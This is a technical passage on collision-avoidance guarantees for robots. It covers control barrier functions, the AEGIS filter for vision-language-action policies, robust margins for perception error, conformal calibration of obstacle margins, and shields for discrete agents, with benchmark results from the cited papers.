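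| Trim | The software drops the 20% of points farthest from the centre, then keeps the largest cluster | Real parts of the obstacle disappear |
| Enclose | The software fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining points | The ellipsoid need not contain the points that are gone |

The trimming step can break the enclosure condition even when the sensors are perfect. Suppose an upright can is 30 cm tall and 8 cm across, with points spread evenly over its side. Trimming removes the top 3 cm and the bottom 3 cm. The smallest ellipsoid around the remaining points extends past both ends of the can along its axis, so it covers most of what was trimmed. But at the height of the real rim, the ellipsoid's radius is only 85% of the can's, so the rim sticks out by about 6 mm. The error would be larger for a frying pan. If the handle accounts for 15% of the points and they are the farthest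 from the centre, trimming removes the whole handle.

The guarantee covers only the one obstacle that is named, because the quadratic program has a single constraint. If that obstacle is a milk carton, the arm can knock over the glass next to it even when the theorem holds in full.

### Collisions on SafeLIBERO

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark they built by adding everyday objects as obstacles to 16 simulated manipulation tasks. Each task has two scenarios, one with the obstacle near the target object and one with it in the arm's path. Each of the 32 scenarios has 50 random arrangements, for a total of 1,600 episodes. The base policy was π0.5. The table gives the share of episodes without a collision, first with the gripper limited to translation and then with the full set of actions, including rotation.

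| Task group | π0.5, translation | AEGIS, translation | π0.5, full | AEGIS, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (varied layout) | 15.3% | 75.5% | 14.0% | 68.0% |
| Goal (varied command) | 23.8% | 81.5% | 20.0% | 76.5% |
| Object (varied target) | 23.0% | 74.8% | 18.0% | 71.3% |
| Long (several subgoals) | 12.8% | 79.6% | 16.5% | 59.8% |
| Average | 18.7% | 77.9% | 17.1% | 68.9% |

AEGIS also raised task success, from 50.9% to 68.1% with translation only and from 57.8% to 67.5% with full actions, partly because the unfiltered policy often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target.

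AEGIS still collided in 22% and 31% of episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions mainly to perception rather than control. If they are right, the theorem still holds, but its assumptions were not met. In their plot of an approach to an obstacle, h stays positive throughout, which suggests that the controller worked as intended in that case.

In later tests by Wilkinson and colleagues, AEGIS avoided collisions in 73.0% of episodes. The simulator supplied the correct obstacle names, so mistakes by the vision-language model could not have caused the collisions in the other 27.0%. The tests also used a different control rate and a different way of counting collisions, so the difference from the earlier 68.9% doesn't measure the effect of correct names.

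English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, took even the obstacles' positions from the simulator. Their filter corrects a sequence of ten actions while the policy is still generating it. It avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes, and they attribute some of the remaining collisions to arm links that their constraint leaves out and to shapes that underestimate the clearance an object needs.

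Neither AEGIS nor the filter with known positions did better in every scenario. AEGIS ranged from 32% to 100%. In the scenario where it reached 32%, the filter reached 100%, as one would expect if AEGIS had misplaced or misjudged the obstacle. In another scenario, AEGIS reached 78% and the filter only 46%. The methods differ in more than their source of positions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of perception.

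AEGIS constrains only the end-effector, so a rotating gripper can swing a carton into an obstacle while the gripper itself stays clear. Better cameras would not prevent that collision, and Hu and colleagues don't list this omission among their causes of collisions. The clearest evidence of its effect comes from Wilkinson and colleagues, who tested their own filter with and without protection for the held object. With only the arm protected, 76.7% of episodes were free of collisions, and protecting the held object as well raised this to 91.2%. The gain was largest in the Long group, from 69.0% to 94.0%, which is also the group in which AEGIS did worst with full actions.

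AEGIS also depends on the obstacle staying still. Park and colleagues imitated its design with a filter that receives the obstacle's true position at the start of an episode and never updates it, and they added obstacles that cross the workspace in 1.5 seconds. With this filter, the robot collided in 21% of episodes with stationary obstacles and 71% of episodes with moving ones, averaged over the four task groups. With moving obstacles, it collided in 76% of episodes without a filter and 27% when the software tracked every object and updated its position at each step.

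## Worst-case margins for errors in shape and position

Suppose the robot's estimate of the gap between the cup and the column above the laptop is off by at most 3 cm, for example up to 1 cm from the cup's position and up to 2 cm from the laptop's edge. A filter can use this limit to tighten the barrier condition so that it holds for every true gap within 3 cm of the estimate.

### Tightening the barrier condition

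Write x for the true state, x̂ for the estimate and ε for the largest possible error, so that ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε. The barrier condition is

c(x, u) = A(x) + B(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

where A = ∇h·f is the rate at which h changes without any command and B = ∇h·g is the effect of the command on that rate. The condition has to hold at x, but the filter can evaluate it only at x̂.

Dean and colleagues bound the difference with Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how steep a function is: if it equals K, the function changes by at most Kε between two states that are ε apart. Let K_A, K_B and K_α be the constants for A, B and α(h). Adding up the three possible changes gives

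|c(x̂, u) − c(x, u)| ≤ ε(K_A + K_α + K_B‖u‖).

The command multiplies B, so an error in B does more harm when the command is large. It follows that c(x, u) ≥ 0 whenever

A(x̂) + B(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ε(K_A + K_α + K_B‖u‖).

If some command strictly satisfies the tightened condition at every estimate that can arise in the safe set, h is a measurement-robust control barrier function. By the theorem, any sufficiently smooth controller that meets the tightened condition keeps the true state in the safe set. When ε = 0, the condition is the ordinary one.

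The filter still finds the command nearest to the policy's, but the problem is no longer a quadratic program because the constraint now contains ‖u‖, which is not linear in u. The constraint requires the length of a vector to be at most a linear expression. The points that satisfy such an inequality form a cone, and a problem with constraints of this type is called a second-order cone program. It is still convex, so any local optimum is global, and standard solvers can solve it inside a control loop.

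In the one-dimensional cup example, h = d, A = 0 and B = −1 everywhere. Neither A nor B varies, so K_A and K_B are zero. The function α(d) = 2d has slope 2, so K_α = 2. With an estimated gap of 0.10 m and an error of at most 0.03 m, the condition becomes

2 × 0.10 − v ≥ 2 × 0.03, or v ≤ 0.14 m/s,

compared with 0.20 m/s for a perfect estimate. The true gap could be as small as 0.07 m, where the original condition allows 2 × 0.07 = 0.14 m/s. The tightened limit is therefore exactly what the worst case needs.

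For an estimated gap d̂, the speed limit is v ≤ 2(d̂ − 0.03), which is the same as widening the column by 3 cm. Since d̂ is at most d + 0.03, where d is the true gap, the speed never exceeds 2d, and the two-line proof applies to the true gap again. However, the margin makes some free space unusable. If the policy keeps pushing, the cup approaches an estimated gap of 3 cm, where the true gap can be anywhere from 0 to 6 cm.

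### When the tightened condition asks too much

The distance d is a convenient barrier function because its slope is constant. The superquadric column from the laptop scene has h = (τ₁/0.17)⁴ − 1, which gets steeper as the cup moves away. Suppose α(h) = 2h, the cup appears to be 10 cm from the edge, and the error is again at most 3 cm. The Lipschitz constants have to cover the steepest part of h within the workspace. If the workspace extends 50 cm beyond the edge, K_α ≈ 2,900 and K_B ≈ 6,400.

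With the cup at rest, the left side of the tightened condition is 10.7 and the right side is 86. Retreating widens the gap, because each metre per second of retreat adds 94 to the left and 193 to the right. No command satisfies the condition, even though slowing the arm from 0.114 to 0.090 m/s would be enough in the true worst case.

Dean and colleagues give a formula for the largest error that the condition can tolerate at a given estimate:

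ε < max{ ‖B(x̂)‖/K_B, (A(x̂) + α(h(x̂)))/(K_A + K_α) }.

For this column, the formula gives 1.5 cm when the cup is 10 cm away and 3.6 mm at the edge. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) note the general problem in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* that a measurement-robust barrier function may not exist even where an ordinary one does.

A filter can instead look for one command that satisfies the original condition at every state within the error bound. This gives the exact worst case for the cup, but it can be too cautious in a real room. If a narrow vase stands in the way and could be slightly to the left or to the right within the error bound, no sideways motion satisfies the condition in both cases, and the arm may stop. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) reports that existing methods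 have this problem and also become slow when the state has many dimensions.

Their own filter takes the worst case of A + α(h) over the possible states but evaluates B only at the estimate. The condition can therefore fail only if B at the true state differs from B at the estimate. After the filter has chosen a command, the software computes how much this difference could reduce the margin by which the command satisfies the condition. If the margin is at least as large as the greatest possible reduction, the command is provably safe.

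The table shows these methods applied to the superquadric column when the cup appears to be 10 cm from the edge and the error is up to 3 cm.

| Condition | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|
| No allowance for error | 0.114 m/s |
| Exact worst case | 0.090 m/s |
| Worst case for A + α(h) only | 0.063 m/s |
| The same, with the certificate | 0.046 m/s |
| Lipschitz constants for the 6 cm range of possible positions | 0.022 m/s |
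| Lipschitz constants for the whole workspace | no valid command |

Only the first row is unsafe. The other rows differ because some methods bound the same 3 cm error more loosely than others, so choosing an h that allows a tighter bound can recover more speed than buying a better camera.

Rober and colleagues also trained a neural network to choose a smaller margin. With this version, a four-legged robot crossed an obstacle field despite drift in its position estimate that made it collide when it used a standard filter. The learned margin has no formal guarantee.

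An engineer can design the filter of Nanayakkara and colleagues without knowing ε. The filter subtracts γ₁‖B‖ + γ₂‖B‖² from the left side of the ordinary condition, where γ₁ and γ₂ are positive constants that the engineer chooses. For the one-dimensional cup with γ₁ = 0.04 and γ₂ = 0.01, the limit is v ≤ 2d̂ − 0.05. An error of up to 2.5 cm then leaves the cup outside the column, and an error of 3 cm can let it settle at most 5 mm inside. Such a barrier function exists whenever an ordinary one does, if the commands have no limits. But the engineer still needs ε to know whether the cup will stay outside the column. Rober and colleagues also object that fixed constants do not adapt when the error grows.

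Dean and colleagues' definition also allows commands of any size. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) accounts for both motor limits and estimation error. It constructs a set that changes over time and proves that the true state is safe whenever the estimated state is in this set.

### The Segway test

Dean and colleagues tested their robust filter on a simulated Segway, which had to keep its pitch angle within limits. They trained a regression model on 800 labelled images to estimate the Segway's position and pitch from a virtual camera, and they set the error bound ε to 0.2. The ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, with estimation errors of up to 0.183. The robust filter kept it inside, although the error in that run reached 0.201, which exceeded the bound and so was not covered by the theorem.

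The theorem's guarantee may not carry over to the program for two more reasons. The researchers estimated the Lipschitz constants from the steepest slope between neighbouring points on a grid, which can miss a steeper slope between those points. The theorem also requires a smooth controller, but they proved smoothness only for a version with a slack variable, which does not strictly enforce the safety constraint.

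### Which point-cloud errors a margin can absorb

The theorem applies to a scanned scene only if the state includes the positions and shapes of the obstacles. The result is then useful only if the errors in the point cloud have a small enough bound.

Noise is bounded by η if every measured point lies within η of the spot on the surface that produced it. In practice, an engineer can choose an η that covers nearly all points, but a few stray ones usually lie farther away.

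A margin can also cover the gaps between points. A depth camera with 640 pixels across a 70° view places points about 2 mm apart on a surface that faces it from 1 m away. On a surface tilted by 80°, the spacing grows to about 13 mm in the direction of the tilt. Let ρ be the largest distance from any spot on the surface to the nearest spot the camera sampled. Every part of the surface then lies within ρ + η of a measured point, so spheres of that radius around the points cover the surface. A robot that starts outside the object and never enters a sphere can't touch the object.

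Liang, Yang and Dai (2025), in *Point Cloud-Based Control Barrier Functions for Model Predictive Control in Safety-Critical Navigation*, build a barrier function for a mobile robot in this way. It is

h(x) = min over all points p of ‖x − p‖² − δ²,

where δ is a fixed safety distance. A positive h only means that the robot is clear of the measured points. To protect the real surface, δ has to include the robot's own radius as well as ρ and η. A round robot with a radius of 25 cm would need δ = 28 cm if ρ is 1 cm and η is 2 cm. Liang and colleagues also filter the cloud to remove noise, and δ has to cover any real surface that the filter deletes.

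Outlier removal is safe only if every part it deletes is close to points that remain. A filter that thins a dense cloud evenly increases ρ by a known amount. The trimming in AEGIS can remove a pan's whole handle, and no small margin can make up for that. Keeping a stray point, by contrast, only adds an unnecessary sphere to the forbidden region.

Occlusion, where one surface hides another, causes errors as large as the hidden part. A camera that sees only the front of a box gets the same image whether the box is 10 cm or 30 cm deep, and a 3 cm margin around the front face does not cover the sides or back. The example also violates the theorem's assumption that the measurement determines the state. No estimator can tell the two depths apart, because they produce the same measurement.

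If the software treats all unseen space as occupied, hidden surfaces can't cause the constructed safe set to include unsafe states. However, the robot then can't reach behind anything until a camera has looked there.

Transparent and shiny objects are harder because a depth camera may measure the space they occupy as empty. Depth cameras that emit light measure the light that returns, but much of it passes through a drinking glass, so the camera may return no point for the glass or a point on the wall behind it. If the wall is 1 m behind the glass, that point is off by 1 m. A polished pan can reflect the light away from the camera, or reflect another object so that the measured point appears to lie behind the pan. Counting pixels without a depth value as occupied helps when the point is missing, but not when the camera returns a point on the wall.

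If the software misses an object entirely, there are no points to surround with spheres and no estimated distance from which to subtract 3 cm. A margin that protected against every missed object would have to fill the room. Engineers can usefully limit only how often such errors happen, and they have to estimate that rate from data, as they often do for ε.

### Poisson safety functions for the whole arm

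The cup example treats the robot as a single point, but the robot's elbow can also hit the laptop. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to the arm's entire surface.

As in their filter for vision-language-action models, the software computes h from the occupied cells of the workspace. A single function covers all the free space. It is the solution of Poisson's equation,

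∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f, with h = 0 on every obstacle surface,

where x, y and z are positions in the room and f is a negative function that the engineer chooses. The solution behaves like the temperature in a room that is heated throughout while its walls stay at zero: it is positive everywhere in the free space and falls smoothly to zero at the obstacles.

The smoothness matters because the filter needs the slope of h. In a gap 40 cm wide between two flat obstacles, the distance to the nearer one rises to 20 cm in the middle and then falls, so its slope jumps from 1 to −1. With f = −2, Poisson's equation in one dimension gives h = d(0.40 − d), whose slope passes through zero without a jump.

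Because the filter can't check infinitely many points on the arm, the software selects sample points so that every spot on the surface is less than a distance s from one of them. It also enlarges all obstacles by s. The filter keeps the sample points outside the enlarged obstacles, which puts them at least s from the real ones. Since every spot on the arm is less than s from a sample point, the whole arm is in free space.

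The theorem assumes that the map contains every obstacle in full, so errors in a point cloud would need an allowance in addition to s. With s = 10 cm and a combined 3 cm for noise and gaps, the software would have to enlarge the obstacles by 13 cm. The theorem also covers only the arm, so a held cup would need its own sample points.

In most of the hardware tests, the spacing s was 10 cm, which gave 30 sample points on a seven-joint arm. A spacing of 5 cm gave 121 points. At 20 cm or more, the enlarged obstacles left so little room that the quadratic program sometimes had no solution. The workspace was a 2 m cube divided into one million cells. On average, the software solved Poisson's equation in 2 milliseconds and the quadratic program in 3 milliseconds.

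An operator deliberately steered the arm towards stationary obstacles, and h stayed positive at the sample points. In another test, the arm moved between two targets more than 25 times in under four minutes without a violation. To test moving obstacles, the researchers drove a second robot arm with a ball attached into the workspace, sometimes by hand. In the runs they plot, h stayed positive at every sample point. They don't report a collision rate over a stated number of trials.

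The moving obstacle did not test the system's perception. The software built the map from the second arm's joint angles and a simplified model of its shape, so there were no hidden surfaces or missing points. Wilkinson and colleagues leave live maps from 3D perception to future work.

The barrier condition includes an added term that grows with the square of the slope of h, to allow for delays and small errors in the joint readings. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that a purely quadratic term generally guarantees only that the system stays within an enlarged version of the safe set. A small intrusion into the 10 cm buffer is therefore possible, and it would violate the theorem's premise that every sample point stays outside the buffer.

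### Barriers measured in joint angles

Long, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Configuration-Space Barriers for Manipulation Planning and Control*, work directly from a point cloud and measure distance in joint angles. The distance to a measured point is how far the joints would have to turn before some part of the arm touched it. The value h is the smallest of these distances, or the smallest turn that would make the arm hit itself, if that is less.

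Computing these distances exactly is too slow, so two neural networks approximate them. On test data, the network for obstacles was wrong by 0.041 radians on average. At the base joint of an arm reaching out 70 cm, that error would correspond to about 3 cm at the gripper. The average does not bound the worst case, and the root-mean-square error of 0.073 radians indicates that some errors were much larger.

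This affects the path planner, which uses h to find collision-free regions of joint angles. If h were exact, a single query would show that every set of joint angles less than h away from the current one is safe. The planner subtracts a margin of 0.05 radians from h to allow for errors. Its paths are provably collision-free only where the combined error of the network and the point cloud stays below that margin.

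The controller that follows the path uses a probabilistic condition. The software runs the network several times for every measured point, each time with random parts of the network switched off, and keeps the ten results that look most dangerous. Each result gives a possible value of h, its slope and its rate of change due to moving obstacles. The filter requires the barrier condition to hold with probability at least 90% under every probability distribution within a Wasserstein distance r of these ten samples. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

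With the paper's settings of ten samples and r = 0.02, this requirement means that the barrier condition must hold for the worst sample with a margin of 0.2 times the largest joint speed. The margin grows with the command, as in Dean and colleagues' condition, but the problem remains a quadratic program because the margin depends on the largest joint speed instead of ‖u‖.

The same rule applied to the cup would give v ≤ 2d/1.2, where d is the smallest gap among the samples. If d is 0.07 m, the limit is 0.117 m/s, which is stricter than the worst case requires. If all ten samples give 0.10 m but the true gap is 0.07 m, the limit is 0.167 m/s, which is too fast. The protection therefore depends on whether the samples include the error that actually occurs. They can miss an error caused by a surface the camera never saw, because switching off parts of the network doesn't add points there.

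Long and colleagues compared four controllers in simulation. They ran 500 trials for each setting with a two-joint arm and 50 for each setting with a six-joint arm. The table shows the share of trials in which the arm reached its goal safely.

| Controller | Two joints, static | Two joints, moving | Six joints, static | Six joints, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracking only | 87.4% | 11.2% | 68% | 18% |
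| Ordinary barrier filter | 98.2% | 63.8% | 88% | 70% |
| Predictive control by random sampling | 100% | 68.4% | 90% | 86% |
| Distributionally robust filter | 100% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |

The improvement over the ordinary filter is large, especially with moving obstacles. But 50 successes out of 50 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of 94%. In the six-joint test with moving obstacles, the simulator supplied the obstacles' positions and velocities, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of errors in measuring them.

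On a real six-joint arm, a depth camera supplied the point cloud, and the software estimated the velocities of moving objects from printed markers on them. Long and colleagues report planning times over 20 trials and show the arm avoiding obstacles, but give no success rate for the controller. They chose r by trial and found that values between 0.01 and 0.04 worked reliably. The method does not check whether the true distribution of errors lies within r of the samples, so the 90% is a design setting, not a measured probability of safety.

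## Statistical bounds on missed and misplaced obstacles

Conformal prediction uses errors measured on held-out examples to set a margin that contains the true value with a chosen probability, called the coverage. It doesn't need an upper bound on the error.

### From measured errors to a margin

Suppose an engineer scans a table in each of 400 rooms and measures the laptop on each table by hand. The engineer then scores each table by how far the software would have to enlarge its fitted shape to enclose the whole laptop. The perception model must not have trained on these tables, because it might then do better on them than on new ones.

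The margin for the next table comes from sorting the scores. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, give the argument behind this step. If the new table comes from the same source as the other 400, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the joint ranking. With N examples, the probability that the new score is at most the k-th smallest old one is therefore k/(N + 1), or slightly more if some scores are equal. To allow an error rate of ε, the engineer uses the score with rank

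k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

For 400 tables and an error rate of 5%, 401 × 0.95 = 380.95, so the margin is the 381st smallest score. If that score is 2.8 cm, the software enlarges every fitted shape by 2.8 cm. The enlarged shape encloses the laptop on a new table with probability 381/401, or 95.01%. The remaining 19 tables had scores at or above the margin, and the margin and the probability would be the same whether the worst score was 4 cm or a metre.

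The ranking argument works for any distribution of errors and any perception model, although a bad model gets a larger margin. It requires the 401 scores to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but 400 video frames of a single table are not exchangeable with a frame of a different table. Similarly, a margin calibrated on office desks has no guaranteed coverage in kitchens.

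### How many environments a small error rate needs

The rank k can't exceed N, because there is no 401st score among 400. So (N + 1)(1 − ε) must be at most N, which means that

ε ≥ 1/(N + 1).

With 400 environments, the engineer can claim an error rate of 1 in 401, about 0.25%, by using the largest score as the margin. For any smaller error rate, the formula returns an infinite margin, so the robot is not allowed to move. An engineer who wants 1 in 1,000 needs at least 999 environments, even if the perception system made only tiny errors in the first 400.

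The 95.01% is also an average over all the sets of 400 tables that the engineer might have drawn. Feldman and colleagues note that the coverage from any one set follows a Beta distribution if the scores are independent and continuous. For the 381st of 400 scores, this distribution has a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, and about one set in a hundred gives coverage below 92%. To be 99% confident that their set gives at least 95%, the engineer must use the 390th score.

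The table shows the fewest environments that can support an error rate when the margin is the largest score.

| Error rate | On average over calibration sets | With 99% confidence in the set used |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 46,050 |

Each of these is a separate room where somebody has measured the obstacles' actual positions. Simulation makes such rooms easier to produce, but the simulated rooms have to resemble the real ones.

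### The robot's path changes the errors

So far each table has had one scan. A robot with a moving camera sees the same room from many positions, and the perception error depends on the position. One option is to place the camera at random positions in many rooms, pool all the errors and choose a margin that covers 95% of them.

That margin can fail as soon as the robot uses it. Suppose a room has 400 camera positions. A margin of 5 cm around the detected obstacles is enough from 390 of them, or 97.5%. From the other 10, all beside a cabinet, a chair is half hidden and the margin would have to be 70 cm. If the planner's route to the goal runs past the cabinet, the 5 cm margin will be too small at some point on every trip. The margin may even cause the planner to choose that route, since enlarged obstacles can block a more direct one.

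When the robot acts on the corrected map, its new route changes what the camera sees, so the errors are no longer exchangeable with the calibration errors. This effect is called closed-loop distribution shift. Recalibrating on views from the new route gives a different margin, which can change the route again.

Feldman and colleagues built a warning system whose guarantee is limited in this way. A person watches a robot's trajectories and stops any that become unsafe. From as few as 25 stops, the software marks out a region that should contain a chosen share of the states where the robot will become unsafe in future. With 25 examples, that share can be at most 25/26, or about 96%. The guarantee covers only the policy the person watched. But Feldman and colleagues also use the region to steer a quadcopter away from unsafe states, and the altered policy may become unsafe in places the original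 never reached.

This circular dependence is harder to resolve when the robot shares its space with people, because they react to it. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls the result an endogenous distribution shift, since the controller causes it by changing its margin, and looks for a margin at which the behaviour of the robot and its neighbours settles. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that one iterative calibration method has a proof of this kind of convergence under certain conditions, but no proof of coverage after each intermediate update.

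Other methods correct the margin at every update. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) treats a calibrated threshold as valid only for the policy that produced the data, so it adds an offset that bounds how much the scores can change under the next policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) likewise enlarges the robot's safety radius. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights the calibration data to allow for the way the new policy was chosen. According to *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026), the guarantee from this reweighting holds on average over calibration sets and may not hold for a particular one.

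### Perceive with Confidence

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler solution for rooms where only the robot moves. It gives each room a single score, taken from the robot's worst view of it.

Their robot is a four-legged machine that walks across a room full of chairs. A pretrained neural network finds objects in the depth camera's data and puts a box around each one. Let qᵢ(s) be the smallest distance by which the software would have to extend every box in room i, on every side, so that the boxes cover all the obstacles visible from state s. The score of the room is

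Uᵢ = max over all sampled states s of qᵢ(s).

In the room with the cabinet, the score is 70 cm, even though 5 cm is enough almost everywhere.

This score depends on the room and the detector but not on the planner, the margin or the robot's route, so a new room's score stays exchangeable with the calibration scores. If the new room's score is at most the margin, the extended boxes cover the visible obstacles from every sampled state, including those the robot visits.

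With 400 simulated calibration rooms and an allowed error rate of 15%, taking the worst case over views gave a margin of 0.75 m, while pooling them gave 0.05 m. A 0.75 m margin around a laptop on a table would rule out most of the space that an arm can reach, so the worst-case method would need a much more accurate detector there.

The walking robot recovers some of the lost space by combining several views. Its software counts a spot as occupied only if every view of it so far has marked it as occupied. If the boxes from each view cover the real chair, so does their overlap, which shrinks quickly as the robot walks. Combining views this way would be dangerous with the pooled margin, because a single bad view is enough to mark part of a real chair as free space, and no later view can correct the error.

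### From a correct map to a safe walk

The planner only has to keep the robot inside the space the map marks as free. Calibration covers only the obstacles the camera can see, so the planner treats hidden areas as unknown and keeps the robot out of them until a camera view shows they are clear. It also rejects any motion after which a collision would be unavoidable, such as walking towards an unseen corner too fast to stop in time.

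If the map's free space never includes part of an obstacle, a planner of this kind never causes a collision. The map is correct in at least 85% of new rooms, so the robot gets through at least 85% of them without a collision. Dixit and colleagues allow any planner with the required safety check. A control barrier function filter could take this role if its conditions on braking, tracking and feasibility hold.

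The map's free space only grows, so an update can't put the robot outside the constructed safe set, which can happen with a barrier filter.

### Tests in rooms full of chairs

The first version of *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) compares the worst-case margin with the pooled one, with the same planner for both. The simulated robot had 140 seconds to reach a goal about 7 m away in an 8 m by 8 m room with one to five randomly placed chairs. The real robot had 60 seconds in each of 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs. A run counts as a misdetection if the map at any point marked part of a real obstacle as free.

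| Test | Margin | Collision | Misdetection | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 simulated rooms | Worst view | 0% | 7% | 90% |
| 100 simulated rooms | Pooled views | 1% | 67% | 99% |
| 30 real configurations | Worst view | 10% | 6.6% | 70% |
| 30 real configurations | Pooled views | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The misdetection column directly tests the calibration. In simulation, the misdetection rate stayed below the allowed 15% with the worst-view margin but was more than four times that limit with the pooled margin. The researchers repeated the comparison with other error rates, and the pooled margin exceeded its limit every time.

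With the pooled margin, the robot nevertheless collided only once in 100 simulated rooms, because errors in the map do no harm if the robot doesn't walk near them. To remove this luck, the researchers put a single chair on the straight line between the start and the goal. The collision rate then exceeded 15% both with the pooled margin and with the uncorrected detector.

In simulation, the robot arrived in 90% of runs with the worst-view margin and 99% with the pooled margin. The real robot arrived more often with the worst-view margin, because half of the runs with the pooled margin ended in a collision. A passage about 1.8 m wide between two chairs left the robot roughly 0.4 m of free space.

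The 30 hardware runs produced three collisions (10%) and two misdetections (6.6%), so at least one collision happened with a correct map. The theorem assumes that the robot knows its own position and that the planner has an accurate model of the robot's motion. Either assumption could have failed, or the measurement of the chairs could have been wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the true collision rate is 2% to 27%, so the hardware test alone can't confirm the 15% limit.

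In an extended version of the paper, Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025) repeated the hardware test at 1.5 m/s instead of 0.4 m/s, with 15 new arrangements of six chairs. The gap between the two collision rates widened from 40 to 46.7 percentage points. They also rotated the simulated chairs randomly and sampled more states. Boxes aligned with the walls fit rotated chairs badly, and the margin rose from 0.75 m to 1.10 m. With a network that predicts the occupied space point by point, calibrated in the same way, the robot reached the goal at least 40% more often than with the boxes and stayed within the 15% limit.

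### What the 85% refers to

If a robot is placed in a new room drawn from the same source as the calibration rooms, the probability that its map is correct from every sampled state is guaranteed to be at least 85%. Each run counts as one success or failure, regardless of how long it lasts.

The 85% is a probability across rooms, not across motions or hours. A robot that works for years in a single kitchen is either in a room where the margin is large enough or in one where it isn't. If the margin is too small, the robot may misjudge the same stool every morning, and the 85% would still be correct for kitchens in general. Likewise, a thousand safe runs in one room add only one room to the evidence. Converting the figure into a failure rate per hour would require more information, such as how often the robot enters a new room.

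Mei and colleagues choose a stricter rank than the basic formula gives, so that the 85% guarantee holds with 99% confidence over the random draw of the calibration set. In the remaining 1% of draws, the set is unusually easy and the margin is too small.

Drawing calibration and test rooms from the same source is a strong requirement. The real-robot test used a margin from simulated rooms with one to five chairs, but the real room held four to eight. Each extra chair adds a chance of a large error, so the real rooms' scores were probably not exchangeable with the simulated ones. Mei and colleagues rely on depth data rather than colour to keep simulation and reality close, which is reasonable but not part of the proof. The jump from 0.75 m to 1.10 m also shows how much the margin can depend on details of the calibration, and a robot that used the smaller margin among rotated chairs would have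 no guarantee.

### Between the sampled states, and after the scene changes

A computer can't check every state in a room, so the maximum in the score is taken over a finite sample. The extended version reports 400 sampled states for the main simulation, and earlier versions report 2,000. Spread evenly over the 64 m² floor, 400 positions would be about 40 cm apart. The planner builds its routes from the same sample, which keeps the robot close to states covered by the calibration. But the robot takes new images as it moves, and a real robot drifts off its route.

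The proof does not cover what the detector does between samples. A chair that the network finds from two neighbouring positions could vanish from the output halfway between them. Denser sampling makes this less likely but makes calibration more work, because each room needs a rendered or recorded view for every sampled state. Ruling it out would require a bound on how fast the network's output can change with the camera's position.

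The score also assumes that nothing in the room moves. If a person pushes a chair into a space the robot has already seen to be clear, the map still marks that space as free, because free space never shrinks. The rule that makes the large margin workable in a static room is therefore unsafe in a room with people. A version for moving objects would have to let old observations expire, so combining many overlapping views would help less.

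### Objects that the detector never reports

Unlike a fixed worst-case margin, the room score partly accounts for overlooked objects. If the detector overlooks a stool in a calibration room, the other boxes have to grow until they cover it. The software always keeps the 15 most likely boxes, so it can always find a large enough distance to expand them, but that distance may be several metres.

The size of the margin depends on how many rooms contain an obstacle that the detector overlooks. With 400 rooms and an error rate of 5%, the margin is the 381st smallest score. If the detector overlooks a stool in 10 rooms, all 10 can fall among the 19 scores above the margin. The margin then stays small, and the 5% error rate includes rooms with an overlooked stool. If the detector overlooks a stool in 40 rooms, the margin is several metres and the robot can hardly move. Calibration then shows, before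 the robot enters a house, that the detector is too poor to support a 5% error rate with a usable margin.

The engineer can count misses only for obstacles that are in the calibration rooms. If none of the rooms has a drinking glass in it, the scores don't show how often the detector overlooks glasses. The engineer also needs the true position of every obstacle, recorded by a method that doesn't share the detector's weaknesses. A depth camera that measures through a glass to the surface behind it can't supply the reference for a detector that uses the same camera.

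### Shields for discrete agents

Some robots can be modelled as moving between a finite number of states by a few discrete actions. For these robots, the counterpart of a safety filter is a shield, which removes unsafe actions from the controller's options. For each state s and action a, the software computes σ(s, a), the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next few steps if the robot takes a and then chooses later actions to minimize that probability. The shield allows a in state s only if σ(s, a) ≤ λ, where λ is the accepted risk.

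This calculation needs the true state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single estimate with a set of states from conformal prediction, which contains the true state with probability 1 − α. The shield then allows an action only if it would be allowed in every state in the set. An object could similarly be given a set of possible labels.

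Suppose a camera image doesn't show whether an aircraft is near the left or right edge of a taxiway. Turning either way could be unsafe. If going straight is also too risky, the aircraft has no acceptable action. A barrier filter has the same problem when no command satisfies all its constraints.

Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on this kind of task. A small wheeled robot in a simulator represented the aircraft and had to follow the centreline of a taxiway. They divided its sideways position into five ranges and its heading into three, giving 15 states, and allowed three actions: left, right and straight. They set aside 15% of 5,500 simulated camera images for calibration. They measured how often each true state led to each predicted set and gave these frequencies to a model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities for a finite model. The results therefore come from calculations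 on a model of the robot over up to 30 steps, not from test drives.

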